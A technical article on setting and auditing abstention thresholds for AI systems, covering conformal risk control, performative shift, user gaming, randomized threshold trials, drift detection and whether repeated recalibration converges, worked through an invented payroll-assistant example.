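# When an AI system's abstention threshold changes the inputs it receives

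## How an abstention threshold is set, and how it can change its own inputs

An abstention threshold is the minimum confidence score at which an AI system answers a task. Below it, the system defers, either by replying that it does not know or by handing the task to a person. Statisticians study such systems under the name selective prediction. For example, suppose a language-model assistant answers employees' questions about pay, leave and tax. It drafts ten answers to each question, picks the most widely supported one, and counts how many of the other nine agree with it. That count is its confidence score. If the score reaches the threshold, λ, the employee gets the answer; otherwise the question goes to the payroll team. Raising λ makes the assistant more cautious and lowers the answer rate u, the share of incoming questions that it answers.

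Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind on Google's Gemini Pro model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They prompted the model itself to judge whether two drafts agree, since correct answers often differ in wording. Agreement is a useful but fallible sign of correctness, because it cannot reveal the error when the model is completely sure of a wrong answer.

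To set λ, an operator needs calibration data as well as the score. Calibration data are labelled past cases, here questions for which somebody has established the right answer and checked the assistant's draft against it. The drafts that the assistant withheld need checking too, because otherwise nobody can tell how many errors a lower threshold would have let through.

### A loss that cannot rise with caution

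The loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or defers. For a question X with correct answer Y,

ℓ(X, Y; λ) = 1 if score(X) ≥ λ and the answer is wrong; 0 otherwise.

For each case, raising λ either changes nothing or turns an answer into a deferral. Deferring lowers the loss from 1 to 0 if the answer was wrong and leaves it at 0 if the answer was right. Since the loss never rises on any case, the average loss cannot rise either. This holds only because λ does not affect the answer itself, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note of their own system.

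The loss is calculated over all incoming questions, not just the answered ones, so a loss of 5% at an answer rate of 50% means that one answer in ten is wrong. Deferral adds nothing to the loss. An assistant that defers everything therefore has zero loss but is useless, which is why the operator looks for the smallest λ that meets the error tolerance. Deferred cases can still go badly. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on enterprise agents that accept or escalate, criticizes abstention rates mainly for missing this, and evaluates the human review path together with the system.

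### Conformal risk control

The standard way to set λ is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. With n calibration cases and a tolerated expected loss α, the operator takes the smallest λ for which

(number of errors at λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

An error is a case that the system would have answered wrongly at that λ. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as a certain error. With n = 199 and α = 0.05 the condition becomes (errors + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, which allows 9 errors. Invented figures for the payroll assistant show the choice:

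| λ | Answered, of 199 | Errors | (errors + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 168 | 18 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 151 | 13 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 132 | 9 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 104 | 6 | 0.035 |

The rule sets λ = 7, which gives an answer rate of about 66%. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, no threshold could meet a 5% tolerance, even with no errors. In that case the method uses the most cautious setting, which for this assistant means deferring everything.

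The expected loss on the next case is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, though it does not require independence.

The proof compares the rule's threshold with λ*, the smallest threshold that gives at most 10 errors among 200 questions, the 199 plus the new one. Finding λ* would require knowing all 200 outcomes. The rule's threshold gives at most 9 errors among the 199, and so at most 10 among the 200 whatever the new outcome, which means it cannot be lower than λ*. Since loss cannot rise with λ, the new question's loss at the rule's threshold is no greater than its loss at λ*. At λ*, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200, at most 10 of which are errors, so its expected loss is at most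 10/200. This last step requires exchangeability. If the threshold changes the population that new questions come from, the new question is no longer equally likely to be any of the 200, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that sometimes do, and for which the same rule lets the expected loss come arbitrarily close to its maximum. When the loss never rises with λ, the cases are independent and the score varies continuously, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 4% in the example, so the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary.

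### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over both the draw of the calibration cases and the new case, so a particular set of 199 may give a threshold with a higher long-run loss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a formula for this variation in the closely related case of prediction sets. For 199 cases, a 5% tolerance and a score without ties, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so a long-run loss of 7% would not be very surprising.

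An operator who wants a statement about the specific threshold in use needs a wider margin, one that shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 0.05 and n = 199, the margin is almost 9 percentage points, more than the whole tolerance. Tighter inequalities exist, but 199 cases is not many for this purpose.

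The rule also does not bound the share of wrong answers among the answers given, which is 9 in 132, or nearly 7%, in the invented figures. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the method cannot target this share directly because accuracy among answered cases may not improve steadily as the cutoff rises, so the proof above does not apply. They instead use a procedure that starts at cautious thresholds and works down, with a confidence bound at each. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) likewise gives separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct.

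An average success rate can also obscure which group the errors fall on. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, and a procedure that always succeeds for A and always fails for B. This procedure meets a 90% target exactly. Besides raising a fairness concern, this matters for a threshold that stays in use because the average holds only while the groups' proportions stay the same.

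### Shifts from outside and shifts that the threshold causes

Suppose 90% of the payroll questions are routine and 10% concern cross-border tax, and that at λ = 7 the expected loss is 3% on routine questions and 23% on cross-border ones. The overall loss is 5%. If the company opens an office abroad and the cross-border share rises to 30%, the overall loss becomes 9%, even though the assistant is no worse at any question than before.

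Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of input to correct answer, the distribution of Y given X, stays fixed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured how it can affect a conformal guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Using 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, they calibrated prediction intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time, then changed only the mix of inputs by resampling the test points so that some input values became more common. Across 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data and 82.2% on the resampled data. The researchers chose the size of the shift, so the eight-point drop doesn't predict how large the drop would be in other systems.

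The office abroad is an exogenous shift, because it would have happened whatever λ was. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of the field, contrasts such shifts with endogenous ones, which the deployed system causes. Its clinical example of an exogenous shift is an ageing population, and its example of an endogenous one is a triage system that alters which patients arrive. Perdomo and colleagues named the study of endogenous shifts performative prediction in 2020.

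In practice, the two kinds of change happen together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at each moment as a weighted mixture of a distribution that responds to the deployed model and another that drifts on its own. An auditor sees only the mixture, so a month's rise in cross-border questions looks the same whether the new office or the threshold caused it. Telling the two causes apart requires evidence of how inputs respond when λ changes.

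A threshold can change its own inputs by two routes, one of which is through users' behavior. Employees who keep getting deferrals on simple questions may stop asking and look up the answers themselves, and those who find that the assistant now attempts cross-border tax questions may send it more of them. They never see λ and react only to the answers and deferrals they receive. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a hard threshold can violate a usual assumption of performative prediction theories, that a small change in the setting produces a proportionately small change in the data. In the table above, moving λ from 7 to 8 turns 28 of the 132 answers into deferrals, and if most of those 28 came from one kind of question, the users who ask that kind would notice.

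The threshold can also change the inputs without any reaction from users. When a system works through a task in steps, a deferral at one step changes the situation it meets at the next. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes robots that follow a language model's plan and ask a person when the next step is uncertain, as when someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave without saying which bowl. A robot with a high λ asks and then picks up the right bowl, while one with a low λ may pick up the wrong bowl and reach states that the first robot never reached. Calibration data collected from the first robot therefore do not contain those states.

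In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) study agents that cause their own shift this way. They note that an agent can calculate how often each candidate policy would take each action, even if it cannot foresee where those actions will lead. In a stable environment, only these frequencies differ between the agent's past and future data, which makes the problem more tractable than it looks. But nobody has comparable knowledge of how employees will respond to a new threshold.

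By either route, the new inputs depend on the old data, because the operator computed λ from the calibration cases and λ then changed the inputs. If the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed, this is feedback covariate shift. On the users' route, that relation may not stay fixed. Employees might send harder problems in the same words as before, leaving out details they used to include. The assistant would then receive the same X with a different distribution of correct answers, and the shift would no longer be a covariate shift.

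### Deployed risk and carried-over risk

A notation that covers all of these cases comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, whose running example is a lender that calibrates a credit threshold while its loan policies affect how people spend. The response map D(λ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once threshold λ is in force. It includes outcomes as well as inputs, so it allows for a change in the relation between them. With Z = (X, Y) for one case, two risks follow:

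- deployed risk, R(λ): the expected value of ℓ(Z; λ) when Z comes from D(λ);
- carried-over risk, R(λ, λ′): the expected value of ℓ(Z; λ′) when Z comes from D(λ).

Deployed risk is the loss of a threshold on the inputs that result from using it. Carried-over risk is the loss that a new threshold λ′ would have on inputs gathered under the old threshold λ. Lee and Zrnic call these performative risk and decoupled performative risk. They write the two arguments of decoupled performative risk in the opposite order, so readers who move between the papers can easily confuse them.

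The labelled cases used for calibration came from D(λ), so calibration chooses λ′ to keep the carried-over risk R(λ, λ′) within α. Once λ′ is in use, cases come from D(λ′), which the calibration data did not sample. The deployed risk R(λ′) measures the harm that occurs on these cases.

The carried-over risk and the deployed risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose the payroll operator raises λ from 7 to 8 for extra margin, and the expected loss falls to 2% on routine questions and 15% on cross-border ones. On the old mix of 90% routine and 10% cross-border questions, the carried-over risk is 3.3%, down from 5%. But suppose the extra deferrals drive away mainly people with routine questions, who can find the answer elsewhere, and cross-border questions now make up 40% of what arrives. The deployed risk is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%. The assistant is more cautious on every kind of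 question, yet its error rate is higher than before. The average loss rose because the cases changed, even though the loss on each fixed case still cannot rise with λ. Prinster and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with agents, where expected loss need not fall steadily once the control setting governs what the agent does.

An assistant that defers everything has zero loss on any inputs, so the response map makes no difference at that setting. Li and colleagues assume that a safe threshold of this sort exists and start their procedure from it. At any other threshold, the carried-over risk is guaranteed to equal the deployed risk only if the inputs do not respond, or if recalibration returns the threshold already in force, since R(λ, λ) = R(λ). A threshold is stable if recalibrating on the data it induces would choose it again. The definitions do not guarantee that repeated recalibration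 will reach a stable threshold.

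## Finding and measuring how users and states respond to the threshold

Calibration data gathered at a single threshold show the response map D(λ) only at that point, so an operator can't use them to predict how inputs would change at another. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If a new threshold brings in harder cases, the deployed risk will exceed the carried-over risk. If it brings in easier cases, the carried-over risk will be too high, which is the safer error.

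### How users change what they send

When an AI defers on a question, users may stop sending it questions of that kind. If they withdraw only the hard ones, the remaining questions are easier and the error rate falls. But users may also withdraw other kinds of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. On each of 7,200 trials, the participant either accepted the AI's output or acted alone. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate accepted its output more often, and they carried these beliefs from task to task. A belief about accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next.

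An employee who keeps getting deferrals on cross-border tax might therefore also stop asking about leave, which would remove easy questions and make the remaining mix harder. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants formed their beliefs from right and wrong outputs, and a deferral may damage trust less than an error does.

Reliable answers can have the opposite effect by encouraging users to send harder tasks, which raises the deployed risk. The most extensive evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of logs from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They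 seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks were among the causes.

These logs are observational. People who stayed for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who left, and some of the change may only reflect users adjusting Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval. Survey evidence is consistent with the logs. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites a finding by Jin and Uchida that people are more willing to delegate difficult tasks when trust and motivation are high, but cautions that stated preferences may not match behavior.

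In the logs, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a rise in deferrals at an unchanged λ may mean that users have begun to send harder work.

A system that asks often can also change how people treat its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These prompts differ from abstentions because the agent asks whether or not it is unsure, and Anthropic published the figures in support of a feature that replaces the prompts. Still, an operator who raises λ should expect some reviewers to read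 each deferred case less carefully. Some users will also switch deferral off where they can, and the threshold in force will then differ from the one in the settings.

Software can redirect tasks too. A company with several AI systems may use a router, a program that learns from past results which system should get each task. If the router counts a deferral as a failure, a higher λ leads it to send borderline tasks elsewhere, so the assistant's tasks become easier on average. If it barely penalizes deferrals, it may try the assistant first on every hard task. The operator can replay old tasks through the router with different deferrals and see where it would have sent the next ones, which isn't possible with employees.

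None of these studies varied an abstention threshold and then recorded which tasks users sent. No other published study appears to have done so, although companies may have run such trials privately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about hypothetical tasks, calls for longitudinal studies of whether people keep the same limits on delegation after successes and failures. For now, an operator can use this evidence to predict plausible directions for the response but has to measure its size in their own deployment.

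### Users who game the threshold

An employee who gets a deferral can also reword the question and try again. Adding a missing detail, such as the country where the employee pays tax, makes the question easier and the answer more likely to be right. But if the new wording only makes the assistant's drafts agree, the score rises without any gain in accuracy, and answers to questions with a given score are wrong more often than in the calibration data. Fybish and Susnjak give a clinical example of such gaming, in which a patient exaggerates symptoms to get the follow-up care that a hospital reserves for "high-risk" cases.

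Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their observable features to get a favorable decision. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds abstention to this setting. In its model, the decision-maker first announces a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. Each applicant sees both, then decides whether to alter the features the classifier observes. Altering them lowers the applicant's payoff, and larger changes lower it more. An applicant gains 1 from a positive decision and nothing from a negative decision or an abstention. The decision-maker loses up to 1 for a mistake and a fixed amount c for an abstention.

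For any fixed classifier, the best abstention rule gives the decision-maker an expected loss no higher than having no option to abstain. This is because never abstaining is one of the available rules, and applicants respond to it exactly as they would to a classifier that cannot abstain. The result assumes that the decision-maker anticipates how applicants will respond and picks the best rule accordingly. It is not guaranteed to hold for a threshold calibrated on past data as though nobody would respond.

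A case study in the paper shows when abstention deters gaming. Applicants' true quality x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 are qualified. The classifier accepts anyone whose observed quality is at least 0, but the decision-maker abstains when it is within T of 0. Applicants will move at most K to get a positive decision.

Suppose K = 1 and c = 0.3. Without abstention, every applicant between −1 and 0, a quarter of the total, moves up to 0 and gets accepted, so the loss is 0.25. With T = 1, an unqualified applicant would have to move a distance of more than 1 to be accepted, and acceptance isn't worth moving that far. Those between −1 and 0 therefore stay put and get an abstention, and the loss falls to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

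Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 would also get an abstention if they stayed put, so they now all move to 1. In this example, the average distance moved across the whole population is 1/8 with or without abstention, but with abstention only qualified applicants move. The observed inputs still change, with no one between 0 and 1 and a quarter of all applicants at exactly 1.

Auditors could therefore check for gaming by looking for too few cases just below the threshold and too many just above it, a pattern that should move when λ changes. In the payroll assistant's logs, gaming would appear as repeated questions whose scores rise from 5 or 6 to 7 and then stop rising.

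How well abstention deters unqualified applicants depends on what gaming costs them:

- When K is at most 2, so that gaming is expensive, the best abstention rule always reduces the average distance they move.
- When K is between 2 and 4, it can reduce or increase that distance. At K = 3 and c = 0.3, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.625.
- When K exceeds 4, so that gaming is cheap, abstention leaves the distance unchanged or increases it.

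Rewording a question to an assistant takes a few seconds, so it is probably closer to the low-effort end of this range.

Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that, if the classifier ranks cases sensibly, a decision-maker who expects gaming should not simply add cases to those it would otherwise answer. In their simulations, the best threshold was consistently higher with gaming than without it.

The model assumes that applicants know the rule exactly, calculate perfectly, and can change how they appear but not their underlying qualities. The case study also assumes a single, evenly distributed feature. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note that models of this kind predict sharp jumps in behavior that often do not match what people do. Employees who discover the threshold by trial and error will probably respond more gradually than the model predicts.

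### How a deferral changes later states

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analyzed how such a program can drift away from the states in the recorded data during a multi-step task. A mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the program has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. If it errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow like εT² instead of εT. With ε = 1% and T = 20, that is up to 4 errors instead of 0.2.

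Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to run the program, ask the expert for the right action in each state the program reaches, add these cases to the training data, retrain and repeat. Calibration cases also need to come from the states the system reaches at the threshold in question.

An agent that defers gives a person the chance to break a chain of errors. With a lower λ it defers less and goes for longer without help. Suppose that it defers at each step with the same probability, independently of the other steps. The share of runs that reach step t without help is then (1 − deferral rate)^t:

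| Steps completed without help | Deferring on 10% of steps | Deferring on 2% of steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5.5 |

At a deferral rate of 10%, only about 24 of 199 calibration runs would reach the end of a 20-step task unaided. Lowering the rate to 2% would raise that share to two-thirds. If the last step goes wrong in 15% of unaided runs and 1% of the others, the average error rate at that step rises from 2.7% to 10.3%, purely because the mix of states has changed.

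Real deferrals are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult runs, more of the other runs finish without help and the ratio is smaller than in the table. An operator can measure this directly by recording at each step how many steps have passed since a person last intervened, then comparing error rates across those counts.

The deferral rate can also fall without anyone moving the threshold. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe a theoretical agent that plans for the worst case among the world models it considers plausible, and that can hand any step to a mentor. One parameter sets how pessimistic it is. They prove, under assumptions about the agent's models, that it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while its probability of deferring goes to zero. Calibration data collected early would therefore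 contain many more states that the mentor had steered the agent into than its later experience would.

### Running a randomized threshold trial

Before any trial, the operator needs logs that record, for every task, the threshold in force, the score, the draft answer, whether the system answered or deferred, the user's group and the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that nobody can identify the effect of predictions from data that omit the predictions. They describe settings in which ordinary logs are enough, but in those settings predictions affect only outcomes, not inputs. Users who change what they send violate that condition, so random assignment is safer.

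The operator randomly assigns groups of employees to λ = 7 or λ = 8 over the same weeks. If the company opens an office abroad during the trial, the opening affects both sets of groups, so the difference between them still estimates the effect of the threshold. Comparing the months before and after a change in λ would not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the opening.

Task mix is easier to compare, because no one has to check the answers. The operator counts how many questions of each kind each employee asks, including those taken straight to the payroll team. If the count left those out, a fall in tax questions could mean either that employees have fewer of them or that they have stopped trusting the assistant. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) addresses the same problem with an interface that lets users carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so the researchers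 observe both choices.

To compare losses, the operator scores each group's questions at both thresholds, whichever one was in force. In the invented payroll example from the previous section, where λ = 8 drives away routine questions, the results would be:

| Questions gathered at | Loss scored at λ = 7 | Loss scored at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 7 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| λ = 8 | 11.0% | 7.2% |

Raising λ increases the deployed risk by 2.2 points. Greater caution on the same questions lowers the risk by 1.7 points, but the change in questions raises it by 3.9. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of any new model in the same way, into its performance on current data and the effect of the change it causes in the data. Calculating the 11.0% figure requires checked drafts for questions that the assistant deferred at λ = 8, and these labels are often missing.

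The operator should also compare loss within each kind of question at a common scoring threshold. Suppose the system gets 23% of cross-border questions wrong in one set of groups and 30% in the other. Either the questions differ in ways the categories do not capture, or users have begun to mean different things by the same words. In the second case, corrections that assume covariate shift will not work.

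#### Delayed responses

People adjust gradually. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. A short trial will therefore underestimate the response. If employees close 20% of the remaining gap to their new habits each week, they will have made 59% of the eventual change after four weeks and 93% after twelve. The operator can plot the weekly difference between the groups, continue the trial until it levels off, and estimate the settled response from the final weeks only.

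Delay also makes it risky to switch one group back and forth between thresholds, because habits from one period carry into the next. The usual definition of a response map assumes that deploying the same threshold always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. An operator can test this assumption by moving some groups up to λ = 8 and others down to it, then checking whether they end up with the same mix of questions.

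#### Users who influence each other

If the operator randomizes individual employees, someone at λ = 7 may hear from a colleague at λ = 8 that the assistant is useless for tax questions. Both then stop asking, and the measured difference is too small. Deferrals can also affect both groups, because extra cases from one group lengthen the payroll team's queue for everyone.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss experiments on search rankings that assume no interference between users. They consider this plausible over a short period because people generally don't see each other's clicks. But colleagues in an office talk to each other, and the trial must last long enough for slow responses to appear, so the operator should randomize whole teams or offices. Varying the share of teams at λ = 8 across offices would also show how much of the effect spreads between teams.

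### Estimating sensitivity

Sensitivity summarizes the trial in one number. In the definition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give, a response map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of thresholds,

W(D(λ), D(λ′)) ≤ ε |λ − λ′|.

W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using it on the payroll questions would require a meaningful distance between two pieces of text, which is hard to define. The operator can instead measure how much the distribution of losses changes. When every loss is 0 or 1, the Wasserstein distance between two loss distributions is the difference between their error rates.

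For thresholds λ₁ and λ₂, the estimate is

|R(λ₁, λ″) − R(λ₂, λ″)| / |λ₁ − λ₂|,

where λ″ is the common scoring threshold. Keeping λ″ fixed removes the direct effect of caution and leaves only the effect of the change in questions. In the table, the difference is 6.0 points when λ″ = 7 and 3.9 points when λ″ = 8. The larger figure gives a sensitivity of 0.06 per unit of λ.

With 400 checked questions at each threshold, the 6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points if the questions are independent. But questions from the same team resemble each other, which widens the margin. If each team contributes 20 questions and the correlation within a team is 0.05, the variance almost doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95) and the margin becomes 5.2 points. The sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.11, so an operator who uses it to set a safety margin should take a value near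 the top of that range.

A trial with two thresholds also makes only one comparison, while the definition covers every pair. A trial at λ = 6 and λ = 8 could record a moderate average change and miss that almost all of it happens between 7 and 8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about performative power, their measure of how far a firm can shift its users' behavior. This measure is the largest effect of any available action, so an experiment with one action gives only a lower bound. A trial should therefore include several thresholds across the range the operator might use.

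### Detecting drift that the system causes

A full trial may be too expensive if the operator only wants to know whether the system affects its inputs at all. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a test for this purpose called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. The test divides a feature's range into bands and replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, class 1 in some bands and class 0 in others. After a set number of cases, the trial length, it swaps the predictions. If predictions attract similar cases, the number of cases in each band should rise or fall as its prediction changes. The test measures how the density of each class changes between the first and last cases of each trial period, and checks whether these changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

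Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions for each setting. In these streams, a prediction that matched a case's target made similar cases more common. The method detected this drift more often with longer trial periods and usually missed weak drift with short ones. When the predictions had no effect on the data, it still reported an effect in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but 20% is far more than would be expected from a statistical test at the 1% level, which they used.

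The method worked well when outside changes were gradual, and also when they were sudden, unless they came more often than the predictions were swapped. It can fail if an outside change happens to move cases between bands in step with the trial periods. Conventional drift detectors gave mixed results. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, reliably detected all but the weakest level of self-caused drift when the researchers paired it with a simple threshold classifier. However, it cannot distinguish self-caused drift from other kinds. DDM, which monitors for rising error rates, never detected self-caused drift, because feedback can leave the error rate unchanged or even lower it. An operator who monitors only errors could therefore miss a large change in the questions.

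Detection also became harder when an ordinary classifier handled some of the cases. With the threshold classifier, the detection rate dropped noticeably once it handled 25% of them, because this classifier had already pushed the data into a stable distribution, which left little change to detect. Inputs can also stabilize under an abstention threshold. After two years at λ = 7, the mix of payroll questions may be steady, yet a move to λ = 8 could still change it substantially. A lack of drift at one threshold is therefore poor evidence that the inputs would stay the same at another.

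The researchers found no real datasets with known self-caused drift, so they added it artificially to three existing ones. On the drinking-water and loan data, the method detected all but the weakest drift almost every time. It failed on the credit-card data, in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Errors are also rare in a system with a strict tolerance, so a version that compared wrong answers with right ones might fail in the same way.

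The method's practical drawback is that it deliberately misclassifies some cases. An abstention system could avoid the worst of this by alternating only within a range the operator already considers acceptable. If λ = 7 and λ = 8 are both acceptable for the payroll assistant, it could spend a month answering tax questions that score exactly 7 and deferring leave questions with the same score, then swap the two. Every question would get a treatment that one of the two thresholds allows. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested forced predictions but not forced deferrals, so the operator would have to establish the false-alarm rate separately, for instance by running the same analysis on months without alternation.

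## Working out whether repeated recalibration settles, oscillates or runs away

When the deployed risk departs from the target, an operator will usually recalibrate on the newest data. But the new threshold changes the inputs again, so the next batch of data may require another threshold. Over many rounds, the threshold can settle, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction. The outcome depends on how strongly λ affects the inputs compared with how strongly it directly affects the loss.

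### The 2020 convergence theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a condition under which such a loop settles. They analyzed repeated risk minimization, in which an operator deploys a model with parameters θ, collects the data that result, D(θ), and switches to the model with the lowest average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the model already in force. Three constants determine whether the procedure converges:

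- ε is the sensitivity of the response map, as before, but per unit of θ instead of λ.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. When a data point moves by 1, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, so the loss has a single, clearly curved minimum.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

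If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given θ differs by at most βεd. At the model that is best for the first data set, the slope is zero on those data and at most βεd on the second set. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the best model for the second set is at most βεd/γ away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

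When the ratio is 1 or more, the loop can fail to settle. Take the loss ½(θ − z)², for which β and γ are both 1, and suppose every data point z equals 1 + εθ. Retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, θ settles at 2. With ε = 2 and a start at 1, θ goes to 3, 7 and 15 and keeps growing. If the data respond in the opposite direction, so that z = 1 − 2θ, θ moves from 1 to −1, 3, −5 and 11, in ever wider oscillations. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail to settle when the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity, even if the response is weak.

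The ratio is a worst case over all pairs of models and doesn't measure the direction of the response. A particular loop may therefore still settle when the ratio is above 1, and the ratio can't be used to tell whether a loop will oscillate or run away.

### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ and settles at θ = 0.25, where the expected squared error is 0.1875. The error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where it is 0.1833, because more extreme forecasts make the coin more biased. This optimum is not stable, since retraining from it moves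 θ to 0.267 and then closer to 0.25.

The same paper bounds the distance between a stable model and an optimal one by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by 1. The two models are therefore nearly the same when the response is weak.

Stability is also much easier to audit than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it induces. An auditor recalibrates once on those data and sees whether the setting stays the same. Checking whether a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that model would induce.

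### Why a hard threshold can break the assumptions

For a single case, the loss is a step function of the abstention threshold. A step has no curvature, so γ is zero and the ratio εβ/γ has no finite value. Lee and Zrnic note that only the expected loss needs to be convex and smooth, on every distribution that could arise, so averaging over many cases helps if scores vary continuously. The payroll assistant's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so even its expected loss changes in jumps.

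The response can also jump. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. A payroll operator could face the same problem if employees send tax questions at λ = 7 but stop sending them at λ = 8. Recalibrating on data gathered at 7 might then give a threshold of 8, and recalibrating on data gathered at 8 might give 7. One possible repair is to answer a random share of the questions that score exactly 7. This creates settings between 7 and 8, and one of them is stable if employees respond gradually to the share answered.

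The theorem also assumes that the operator minimizes a loss, whereas in threshold calibration the operator finds the smallest λ that meets a tolerance. The same argument applies, but a more direct quantity can replace the three constants.

### Loop gain

The loop gain k is how far the recalibrated threshold moves when the deployed threshold moves by a small amount. It compares two effects on the carried-over risk R(λ, λ′):

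- a is how much the loss rises, per unit of λ, because the deployed threshold has changed the inputs. It is negative if more caution brings easier inputs.
- b is how much the loss falls, per unit of λ′, because a more cautious threshold answers fewer of the same inputs.

If the deployed threshold rises by a small amount δ, the loss on the new inputs rises by aδ. The operator then has to raise λ′ by aδ/b to bring the loss back to the tolerance, so k = a/b. At a stable threshold, k is the same whether the operator measures the setting as λ or as the answer rate u.

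| Loop gain | After a small disturbance, the threshold |
|---|---|
| above 1 | moves further away in the same direction |
| between 0 and 1 | returns steadily |
| between −1 and 0 | overshoots by less each time and settles |
| below −1 | overshoots by more each time |

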